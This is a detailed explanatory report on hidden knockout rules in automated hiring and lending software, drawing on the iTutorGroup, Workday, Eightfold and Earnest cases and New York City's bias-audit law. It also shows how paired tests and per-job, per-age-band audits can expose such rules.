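Lawyers and journalists often present iTutorGroup as an AI case. Greenberg Traurig called it the first workplace AI settlement, and EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows cited it as an example of why the agency had started an AI initiative. Law360's *Judge approves consent decree in hiring algorithm age discrimination case* (2023) described the companies as "training their hiring algorithm" to reject older applicants.

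The EEOC's own word was "programmed," and the decree uses it too. The alleged rule needs no training and fits on one line:

$$\text{reject if } (\text{female and age} \ge 55) \text{ or } (\text{male and age} \ge 60).$$

The cut-offs are also round numbers, which suggests that a person chose them. They match China's retirement ages at the time for women in office jobs and for men, and may have been taken from them, though this is a guess. A learned model could produce the same cut-offs if it were trained on years of decisions made under such a policy, but a condition written into the software is the simpler explanation.

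If a buyer asks "Does your AI use age?", the vendor could truthfully answer no when separate code reads the date of birth before the model runs and the model never receives it. It is better to ask whether any part of the product uses age, or anything that reveals it, to reject or rank people.

The settlement also bars iTutorGroup from asking US applicants for their date of birth before making a job offer, although the company may ask whether they are over 18. A rule that screens applicants by date of birth cannot work if the form never collects it. A graduation year can still reveal an applicant's age, though, and one appears in the larger case against Workday.

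### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform from 2017 onwards and that every application failed. His résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He once applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

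In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the number and timing of the plaintiff's rejections, together with his allegations of biased training data, made it plausible that Workday's tools were rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. The ruling allowed the case to continue without deciding whether the tools discriminate.

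As a test, Mobley's experience is almost the reverse of the iTutorGroup reapplication, because the tutor changed one fact about herself and reapplied to the same employer, while Mobley applied to different employers as the same candidate. Lin correctly called Workday the "common denominator" of his applications, but they also had his résumé in common. Employers also often choose similar settings. If a hundred of them had each switched on the same knockout rule, an applicant who broke it would have received a hundred rejections without any rule in Workday's code. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that it was sent automatically, but doesn't show who set the rule behind it.

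Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing intent, but the disparate impact claims survived. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone meant it to. These claims don't depend on an explicit rule, since a learned model can have a disparate impact without containing one.

The case has since grown to include claims under California law, which Lin let proceed in June 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She also declined to dismiss a claim that Workday's software flags signs of disability, including gaps in employment history. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications. Responsibility for rejections over gaps can be hard to assign because some employers filter out people with gaps themselves,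 as Fuller and colleagues found. An applicant rejected over a gap cannot tell from the rejection whether a model penalized it or a recruiter had set a filter.

### Workday's AI or the employer's criteria?

Workday argued in 2024 that the discrimination laws don't cover software vendors. Lin disagreed, because those laws cover an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers gave Workday part of the job of choosing whom to reject. She said a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, because the maker takes no part in that decision.

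Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately supplies a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who use it. The lawyer accepted that nobody could successfully sue an employer for intentional discrimination if it didn't know about the rule. Lin wrote in her order that, if the law did not reach agents, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that situation. She treated this gap as a reason to read the law as covering vendors who act as agents.

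The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) turned the spreadsheet example into a working boundary. It allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim if they met three conditions:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

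The group excludes people whom Workday's software screened only on "criteria that were specifically selected by the employer alone."

A recruiter who writes a date-of-birth filter clearly sets the rule, but in many products the employer and the vendor each set part of it. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with the job posting and labels the match "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." If an employer interviews nobody labelled "low," the employer has set the cut-off, but Workday's AI has determined who falls below it. Workday argued that it does not recommend or screen out anyone. Lin answered that Mobley's theory concerns participation in the decision, which is broader than automatic rejection, and that a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation. A vendor may therefore remain in the case even when the employer sets the cut-off.

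It is harder to say whether an employer "specifically selected" a cut-off that the vendor switched on by default and the employer left on. The employer could have changed it, but may never have known it existed. A buyer should probably treat such a default as an undisclosed rule until the vendor has pointed it out.

Workday now cites its customers' choices to argue that the lawsuit should not proceed as a group action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November 2026. One opposes a class action that could cover millions of applicants. The other asks Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions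 they challenge."

Lin will hear the request for a class action on 9 March 2027, according to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026). The applicants have not yet proved any of their discrimination claims.

### Who holds the evidence

In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over documents that may show how its product works, but the applicants in Mobley have found this slow. In January 2026, a week before their class action papers were due, they asked for six more months. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) recorded their complaint that Workday's material was late or incomplete. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports the judge's comment that their lawyers seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel."

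The applicants then asked for the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. Strydom, who writes for a New Zealand consultancy, reports that the court refused in May 2026 because the applicants had not shown that Workday controlled the data. Under Workday's standard agreement, customers own their content. Lin sent back the question of whether Workday still possessed the data because it sat on Workday's servers. In July the court ruled that it did not, because the data is in separate, password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts prohibit it from freely accessing.

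This was a setback from 2025, when Lin thought Workday could probably reach the data it needed to notify applicants, partly because its contracts made an exception for court orders. Workday could not simply hand everything over, but the two rulings don't flatly contradict each other, because the earlier one concerned sending notices and rested on an incomplete record.

The May ruling also let Workday withhold its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match from the applicants. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Strydom concludes that an employer cannot count on its vendor's tests to defend its decisions and needs its own evidence.

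These rulings are less discouraging for a deployer than for applicants, because the deployer already has access to the records that the applicants could not get from Workday. It can see who applied and who failed, and it can submit test applications. It should also have its own settings.

### Telling a vendor's rule from a customer setting

Suppose an employer's tests show that its screener rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than six months. Before accusing the vendor, the employer should list every setting that could affect an application. The list should cover each job separately, because a recruiter may have added a condition to one posting and forgotten it. It should also record each setting's value, who chose it, when and why, and whether it was the default.

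Add-ons also belong on the list. Workday's lawyers told the court that one disputed feature, the Assessment Connector, only connects employers to other companies' AI tools, but they offered no evidence for this. If a product does connect to other companies' tools, a rejection may come from a vendor the employer has nearly forgotten using.

The vendor may have a better record than the employer of which AI features the employer has switched on. Workday acknowledged in court that it can see this for its customers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the court also required Workday to identify the customers using features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. An employer that doesn't know which features are on in its own account can ask the vendor.

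The next step is another paired test, in which the employer changes the settings instead of the applicant. It sends two strong applications, identical except that one has a 12-month gap, first with its usual settings and then with all optional settings off.

| Application | Usual settings | Optional settings off | Likely source of the rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | advance | advance | none |
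| 12-month gap, first possible result | reject | advance | a setting, or something that a setting activates |
| 12-month gap, second possible result | reject | reject | something outside those settings |

If the rejection disappears when the employer turns its settings off, the employer switches them back on one at a time until the rejection returns. If the responsible setting is called "maximum employment gap," the employer has found its own rule. If it is called "skills matching," the name does not explain why an employment gap leads to rejection, and the vendor may have put an undisclosed rule inside a feature the employer turned on.

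The second case suggests that the source is the vendor, but it doesn't prove that anyone wrote a rule. The model may have learned to give gaps a very large weight, or there may be a company-wide setting that the recruiter can't see from their account. Repeating the test in a new account that nobody at the employer has configured would help to rule out such a setting. As with Kula's form rules, the test applications need to be submitted the same way as real ones.

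An employer could also compare results with another customer of the same vendor, although the unconfigured account is a better test. If both customers see a cut-off at exactly six months, a shared rule becomes more likely, but both may have picked six months themselves, which is the same weakness as in Mobley's evidence.

Strydom points out that the product can change after the employer has configured it, as Workday's did when it added HiredScore. A two-year-old list of settings may accurately record what the employer chose but miss much of what the product now does. The list and the tests need repeating after a major update.

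The EEOC warned in 2023 that employers may be liable for discrimination by a tool they did not design, even if the vendor had wrongly assured them that it was fair, HR Dive reported. Identifying who wrote a rule is useful mainly for getting it removed. An employer can switch off its own rule the same day, but it needs the vendor to remove one from the code.

### Kistler v. Eightfold and the right to see a score

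Eightfold also sells hiring software that scores applicants. In Kistler v. Eightfold, the plaintiffs argue that credit-reporting law entitles them to see those scores. They have not proved their case either.

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to companies that assemble reports on people for employers, such as background-check firms, as well as to those that report on borrowers. An employer that intends to reject someone because of such a report must first give that person a copy, and people can dispute mistakes in their files. The argument against Eightfold therefore depends on treating a hiring score like a background report. In its favour, both contain information about a person that an outside company supplies and an employer uses to make a decision. A vendor can answer that it only provides software that employers use to evaluate their own applicants, much as Workday describes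 itself.

If the applicants win, scores could reveal some rules they can't see now. An applicant rejected despite a high score would know that something else had probably decided the outcome. One with no score might suspect that a rule had screened them out before the model ran. Neither could tell from the score whether the employer or the vendor had set the rule, so they would still need the employer's list of settings.

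## New York City's bias audits and the rules they miss

New York City makes employers publish statistics about their hiring tools rather than give applicants their own scores. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms.

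Under the city's guidance, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the employer must publish a summary of the audit results, but the law does not require it to do anything about bad ones. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which characteristics the tool assesses. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer is responsible for making sure that one exists.

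Auditors normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real candidates. They may pool records from several employers, even if the employers hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data instead, and the city sets no requirements for how to create it. Cen and Alur point out that the city also lets auditors decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect. An auditor could therefore do every required calculation from a spreadsheet of past results, without submitting any applications to the tool.

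Some undisclosed rules may fall outside the law. It covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, which the guidance describes as techniques that identify the relevant inputs and their relative importance. A line of code that rejects women over 55 does not do this, because the programmer has already chosen the inputs and the cut-off. A product that consisted only of such knockout rules would probably need no audit.

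### How a tool with a hidden rule can pass

The auditor calculates an impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group) for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool would normally select half of each. A hidden rule rejects all 40 women over 55. The tool selects 480 of the other 960 women, so the women's selection rate is 48% and their impact ratio is 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96.

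Local Law 144 sets no minimum for this ratio, but US employers usually compare it with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidance. Under that guidance, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and may lead to an investigation. This tool passes easily at 0.96, and it would keep passing until its undisclosed rule rejected more than 200 of the 1,000 women.

The published figures would look even better if the rule also rejected men over 55. With 40 of each sex rejected, both selection rates would fall equally and the ratio would be exactly 1. The audit would not show the age difference because it does not cover age. The ratio would also be 1 if the rule acted before the tool assessed anyone, because the 40 women would never enter the tool's records and the auditor would see 480 women selected out of 960.

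The combined categories do help detect some narrow rules. If the rule instead rejected 40 of 150 Asian women, their impact ratio would be 0.73, and the tool would fail the four-fifths test. But the auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which here means fewer than 40 people, so a rule that rejected everyone in such a category could go unreported.

The four-fifths rule may not remain the standard. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring, probably the ones that contain the rule.

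### Few employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University students, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

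The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, so an employer without a published audit may be violating the law, may have concluded that its tool is exempt, or may not use a tool at all. The researchers call this "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, much as Dayforce hides its grades for applicants there.

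Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fail the four-fifths test, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a poor ratio could attract a discrimination lawsuit that would cost an employer far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers withheld bad results, but they did find one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. A buyer who compares vendors by their published audits is probably seeing a favourable selection.

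### The Comptroller's review and a new commissioner

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results that December. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17.

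Only two people complained to the city in those two years. The city's 311 telephone line may be part of the reason, since it correctly routed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls. Complaints are also a poor way to find undisclosed rules, because applicants can't see a product's code, though they may notice that an employer hasn't posted an audit.

The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In 2026 Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of the enforcing department. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff, and a new research and analytics division, and that Levine has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The law firm advises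 companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Stricter enforcement should produce more published audits, but audits that compare only sex and race will still miss the same age rule.

### Differences within single jobs

Pooling different jobs can hide large differences even in the categories an audit covers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online assessment games made by one vendor, pymetrics. For each position, a model trained partly on current employees' results scored applicants between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

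Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio was below 0.8. The researchers then examined each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. By this standard, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that disadvantaged them. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have received a recommendation.

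Bana explained in an interview for Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that if a vendor's models favour a group for warehouse jobs and disadvantage it for finance jobs, these effects can cancel out when the results are averaged. The pymetrics data did not come from a Local Law 144 audit, but the researchers note that the city's example of the calculation appears to merge data across positions and even employers. They recommend a separate calculation for each position.

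This matters for customer settings as well as models. Recruiters often set knockout rules one job at a time. Suppose the 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the earlier example applied for 20 jobs, with 50 men and 50 women per job, and a setting on one job rejected every woman. The overall impact ratio would be 0.95, even though the ratio for that job would be 0.

The researchers' test of statistical significance would not have exposed the age rule either. It requires a $z$ value of at least 1.96, and the difference between 50% and 48% gives

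$$z = \frac{0.50 - 0.48}{\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.51 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000}\right)}} \approx 0.9.$$

The study does not show that anyone wrote a rule into pymetrics's models, and one of its experiments is evidence against a knockout rule shared by all the models tested. The vendor ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. If a shared knockout rule had applied to 1% of applicants, the chance that none of the 939 would have triggered it is less than one in 10,000. The experiment covered only the models, so it could not have revealed a rule in an employer's application form.

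The same study helps show how much a long run of rejections proves, a question raised by the Workday case. Of the people who applied for ten pymetrics positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The vendor reused each person's game results for 330 days, so similar models would tend to reject the same people. A long run of rejections can therefore come from similar models, without any shared rule.

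### Checking one decision at a time

An auditor who suspects a narrow rule can change individual applications instead of comparing averages. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes a way to do this for every applicant. The auditor replaces the applicant's protected characteristics, and any features that stand in for them, with those of the group that does better. Everything else stays the same. The auditor then scores the application again and calculates

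$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_{P \to 0}),$$

where $s(x)$ is the original score and $s(x_{P \to 0})$ is the score after the replacement. If the outcome changes, the auditor flags the decision for a person to review.

This is a paired test that uses every real applicant as a baseline, so it avoids a weakness in the first tests of the invented screener. Changing the applicant's sex made no difference in those tests because the baseline applicant was only 38, whereas a group of 1,000 real women will include some over 55.

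Barach tested the method on simple models trained on two datasets, not on a hiring product, and deliberately let the models use protected characteristics. One dataset was Adult, a standard set of US census records, in which an income above $50,000 stood in for advancing to the next stage. The other was COMPAS, which contains criminal defendants' risk assessments. On Adult, the replacement changed 8% of decisions, and 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances.

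The main result is that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of those wrongly rejected applicants, compared with 6% if reviewers chose cases by group membership. This is less useful than it sounds, because Barach defines a wrongly rejected applicant as one whose rejection disappears after the replacement. An auditor who has made the replacement for everyone already has the complete list.

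When Barach reversed every flagged decision on the Adult dataset, the women's impact ratio rose from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8. Much of the remaining difference came through features such as education and working hours, which the method did not change because Barach classed them as merit. This kind of audit detects only the influence of the features that the auditor chooses to change.

### What averages catch

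The best argument for aggregate audits is that they don't depend on that choice. They use real applicants, with their actual combinations of age, schooling and work history, and they include the effects of rules that nobody thought to test. Suppose a rule on employment gaps rejects 30% of women and 8% of men, and the tool selects half of the rest. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.35 / 0.46 = 0.76, so the tool fails the four-fifths test even if the auditor never considered gaps.

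Small rules can also add up. If three rules each rejected a different 7% of the women, any one on its own would leave a ratio of 0.93, but together they would reduce it to 0.79. Someone who found one of them with a paired test might think it too minor to pursue.

The table compares the two methods on the 2,000 invented applicants, assuming that the model itself does not use sex or age and that the paired audit changes only those two features.

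| Hidden rule | Women's impact ratio | Results changed by the paired audit |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the 40 women over 55 | 0.96 | 20 |
| Rejects the 40 women and 40 men over 55 | 1.00 | 40 |
| Rejects all 50 women who apply for one of 20 jobs | 0.95 | 25 |
| Rejects 300 women and 80 men with long employment gaps | 0.76 | 0 |

The paired audit finds the first three rules but misses the fourth. The impact ratio flags only the fourth, and the buyer would learn from it only that something was reducing women's chances. The buyer would still have to change one feature at a time to find out what.

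A buyer can also ask for a better aggregate audit, since the city's guidance sets only minimum requirements. The most useful additions are separate figures for each job and each age band, and a count of all applicants, including those rejected before the model ran. If the employer has dates of birth, the age bands alone would reveal the rule in the first row, because the selection rate for women over 55 would be zero.

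## Earnest: automatic loan refusals found by a state investigation

Lenders can also turn people away before a model scores them. Earnest, a US company that makes and refinances private student loans, did this until June 2023, according to the Attorney General of Massachusetts. It allegedly refused, automatically, anyone who did not have at least a green card, which gives permanent residence. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and change its practices. The company denied the allegations and any violation of the law, and no court ruled on them because the settlement took the place of a lawsuit.

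The details come from the settlement itself, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. It describes underwriting, the process of deciding whether to lend and at what interest rate, in three stages:

1. "Prescreen decline" came before the applicant had submitted a full application. The immigration rule was here.
2. "Quick decline," also called "quick score," had knockout rules too.
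3. "Risk score" came last. The settlement doesn't mention any knockout rules at this stage.

Earnest used different models at different times to score applicants and recommend whether to approve the loan and what rate to charge. Until 2018, staff could override the recommendation in either direction. Their written policy listed factors to consider in a five-page appendix but did not explain how to balance them. An underwriter could give a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. Applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results.

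### Why a test of the scoring model would miss the rule

Earnest's prescreen refused some applicants before the model scored them, so they would be missing from the model's accuracy figures and from its approval rates by national origin. The same problem arises with a hiring tool that rejects people before scoring them.

Sending invented applicants straight to the model could be even more misleading. If immigration status is not one of the model's inputs, an engineer with a work visa gets the same score as an otherwise identical engineer who is a citizen. The buyer would conclude that status makes no difference, even though it decides the outcome in the finished product.

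A paired test has to start at the first screen, as a real applicant does. The buyer writes one application with excellent finances and submits it three times, changing only the immigration status from citizen to green card holder to work visa holder. Under the alleged rule, the first two would continue to the full application and the third would be refused. Those three results would be enough to place the boundary at the green card, and the timing of the refusal would show that it happened at the prescreen. Immigration status has only a few possible values, so the buyer can test them all instead of using bisection.

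This is harder to arrange for credit products than for hiring products because credit products often look applicants up at a credit bureau, where an invented person has no file. The buyer therefore needs a test environment with made-up credit records. The buyer should also check that this environment includes the prescreen, since a vendor could easily provide one that starts at the scoring step.

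A lender that already uses a product can also count the applicants at each stage. If 10,000 people started an application and the model scored 9,200, someone should be able to account for the other 800. Many will have abandoned the form, but if the software refused some of them before scoring, those refusals need an explanation.

### A weighted input is harder to see

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also objected to Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate in refinancing loans. The US Department of Education publishes this figure, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default on their loans. Earnest turned it into one of several subscores that made up an applicant's total. The office alleged that the rate was more likely to disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants. Earnest stopped using the rate in September 2017.

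People at Earnest chose this input and its weight, so it was as explicit as the immigration rule. But it was not a knockout rule, because other subscores could make up for it. An invented scorecard shows the difference. Suppose an applicant needs 600 points, and the college contributes

$$60 - 4c$$

points, where $c$ is its default rate in per cent. A college with a 2% rate adds 52 points and one with a 10% rate adds 20. Someone with 640 points from everything else passes with either college. Someone with 560 passes with the first (612) and fails with the second (580). The choice between these two colleges changes the decision only for people with between 548 and 579 points from other sources.

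The strong baseline application that works well for knockout rules is a poor choice for weighted inputs, because a strong applicant passes anyway and the buyer doesn't see the input's effect. It is better to use several applicants close to the pass mark, and to record the interest rate as well as the decision, because Earnest offered better rates to people with higher scores. In the years when staff could override the model, the buyer would also have needed to repeat each pair of applications, since a different result might have come from a different underwriter.

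Even if changing the college clearly changed the result, that would not show that the default rate was the cause. Applicants normally give the name of their college, and the software looks up the other data about it. Earnest's models also used school rank, so changing the college could change both inputs. Outsiders who tested Upstart, another lender, by changing only the college faced the same difficulty. A tester who suspected the default rate would have to compare colleges with similar ranks but different default rates.

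### Adverse action notices

US lenders have to explain refusals, which gives loan applicants a source of evidence that job applicants mostly lack. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which implements it. The lender must either send an adverse action notice with its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them.

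The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, covers knockout rules in its official interpretation of this duty. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that refuses someone because of an "automatic-denial factor" must disclose that specific factor. The duty can still apply if the lender calls the first stage a prescreen. A lender has denied an application if it evaluates someone's information before a formal application, decides not to approve them and tells them so.

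A correct notice about Earnest's rule would therefore have named immigration status. It need not have mentioned the green card, because a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB's example is writing "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence." A tester can learn from a notice which feature to vary, but may have to find the threshold by testing.

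For a scored application, the lender must give the principal reasons, and the CFPB accepts several ways of choosing them. One is to compare each of the applicant's subscores with the average for people who just passed, and report the largest shortfalls. For the invented applicant with 580 points, the comparison might look like this:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
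|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 150 | 165 | −15 |
| Credit history | 230 | 240 | −10 |
| Savings | 180 | 155 | +25 |
| College default rate | 20 | 45 | −25 |

The notice should list the college's default rate first and income second. An applicant would learn from it that the lender judged them partly by how other people from their college had repaid their loans.

### How Earnest's notices failed

Earnest's staff could not always give that reason. When they refused someone manually, they picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that various versions of the menu lacked some of the educational factors the models used. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another. The invented applicant might have received a notice that mentioned only income and credit history, and spent a year trying to improve them.

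Regulation B rules this out. Its Appendix C, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, says that a lender does not meet the requirement "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed." The lender should add the missing reason to the form or tick "other" and explain. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that lenders using AI also cannot rely on the sample checklist if its reasons do not fit.

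Earnest introduced a model to generate reasons for the notices, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the application, without being able to see how that model had reached its result.

The settlement doesn't say what people refused under the immigration rule were told, and it doesn't say that the rule was secret. Lenders often publish conditions like this one, and an applicant who reads them doesn't need a test to discover them.

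A lender that has bought its underwriting software can learn more from refusal notices than any single applicant can, because the lender has all of them. It can group refusals by stated reason and look for reasons that no applicant overcomes, however good their finances. If the stated reason is a short credit history, the lender can resubmit the application in its test environment with only that history lengthened. A second refusal does not prove that the notice was wrong, because the application may have failed on several grounds. But if the application is still refused after the lender has corrected every stated reason, something else is probably the cause. Refusals with no stated reason are also worth investigating, although a blank may just be a software fault.

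The lender also has a legal reason to ask the vendor about hidden rules. It must tell applicants accurately why they were refused, and it can't do that if the refusal came from a rule it doesn't know about.

### Who found the rules

The Attorney General's staff investigated Earnest under the state's consumer protection law. The settlement doesn't explain how they first found the immigration rule, but it draws on internal messages, written policies and successive versions of the drop-down menu, and it credits Earnest with cooperating. A buyer can't compel a vendor to hand over such records, and a trial account wouldn't show many of them.

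Earnest was also applying its own rules to its own customers. No vendor was hiding the rules from it, so the case shows what knockout rules in lending look like but doesn't show how a vendor hides one.

If Earnest had been selling its software to other lenders, a buyer's test would very likely have found the immigration rule before it affected a real applicant, provided the test covered the whole application path. Finding the use of the default rate would have taken many more test applications and some luck in choosing colleges. A buyer could have noticed unreliable reasons by testing them as described above, but would probably have attributed the underwriters' overrides to random variation. A test in 2025 would have found neither the immigration rule nor the default rate, since Earnest had dropped both by then, and only records could show who had been affected.

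### The inventory of knockout rules

The settlement requires Earnest to keep such records. It must list every knockout rule that it uses or has developed, with:

- the features that the rule considers
- the threshold for each feature or combination of features
- the periods when the rule was in use
- the results of fair lending tests on the rule.

The entry for the immigration rule would list immigration status as the feature, a green card as the threshold and 30 June 2023 as the end date. With the dates, Earnest can work out which rules applied to someone it refused years ago. The mention of combinations also matters, because a list of single features and cut-offs could not record a rule like the invented screener's pair rule.

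Earnest must test its knockout rules every year and define events that trigger extra tests. It must also name a person, called a "steward," to be in charge of the inventory and the testing. Earnest must keep a separate inventory of its models, covering the algorithms and data used to train them, the parameters of those in use, their dates and their test results. A company that kept only the model inventory, however complete, would have no record of the immigration rule.

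Earnest doesn't have to record in its rule inventory the stage at which a rule acts, who approved it and why, or how many people it refuses. The missing stage is the most serious gap for anyone checking the inventory by testing, because it determines where the test has to start. The settlement also doesn't require Earnest to publish the inventory, although the Attorney General can ask for the underlying data.

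Other terms bar Earnest from using the Cohort Default Rate or school rank in any model and require it to drop the immigration rule from any product that still has it. Its models may not replicate that rule either. This last ban matters because a model trained on past decisions can learn to repeat them. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest had designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce earlier refinancing decisions. Deleting a rule from the code is therefore not always enough, and it makes sense to repeat the paired test afterward.

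Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for its notices and to check the accuracy of each reason on each notice. It has 180 days to review its compliance, up to 90 more to correct any problems and another 60 to report to the Attorney General. It must then report annually for three years.

### Federal rules in late 2026

Some of the federal law behind the case has since changed. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the regulation's "effects test," which had allowed disparate impact claims against lenders. The regulation still prohibits neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies to intentionally favour or disadvantage a protected group.

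The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. Fair housing groups and two other organisations had sued in May to overturn it, but they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. Written arguments in that case will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

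The complaint about the Cohort Default Rate relied partly on unequal effects under ECOA, a claim that would be harder to bring today. Massachusetts also alleged that the practice was unfair under its own consumer protection law, and the CFPB's rule does not change state law.

Federal policy on immigration status has moved further from the Massachusetts position. In January, the CFPB's *Withdrawal of Joint Statement on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026) cancelled a 2023 warning to lenders about refusing noncitizens. The withdrawal says that nothing in ECOA or Regulation B prohibits lenders from considering immigration status, though they still may not use it to discriminate by national origin or race. The Attorney General had argued that Earnest's blanket rule created a risk of such discrimination. In June, the CFPB (2026) repeated that lenders may consider immigration status.

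Lenders must still explain refusals, because the 2026 amendments do not change the section on notices. The CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which gave guidance on notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, but the duty does not come from that circular. A lender that adopted Earnest's immigration rule today would face less risk from federal regulators for having it, but would still have to name immigration status when it refused someone on that basis.

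### Bank guidance on vendor models

Banks also receive federal guidance on managing models, including those they buy. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators in April, replaced guidance from 2011. Its principles apply even when a vendor does not provide the underlying code, data or methodology. Good practice is to understand the product's design, development data and performance, validate it, and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes.

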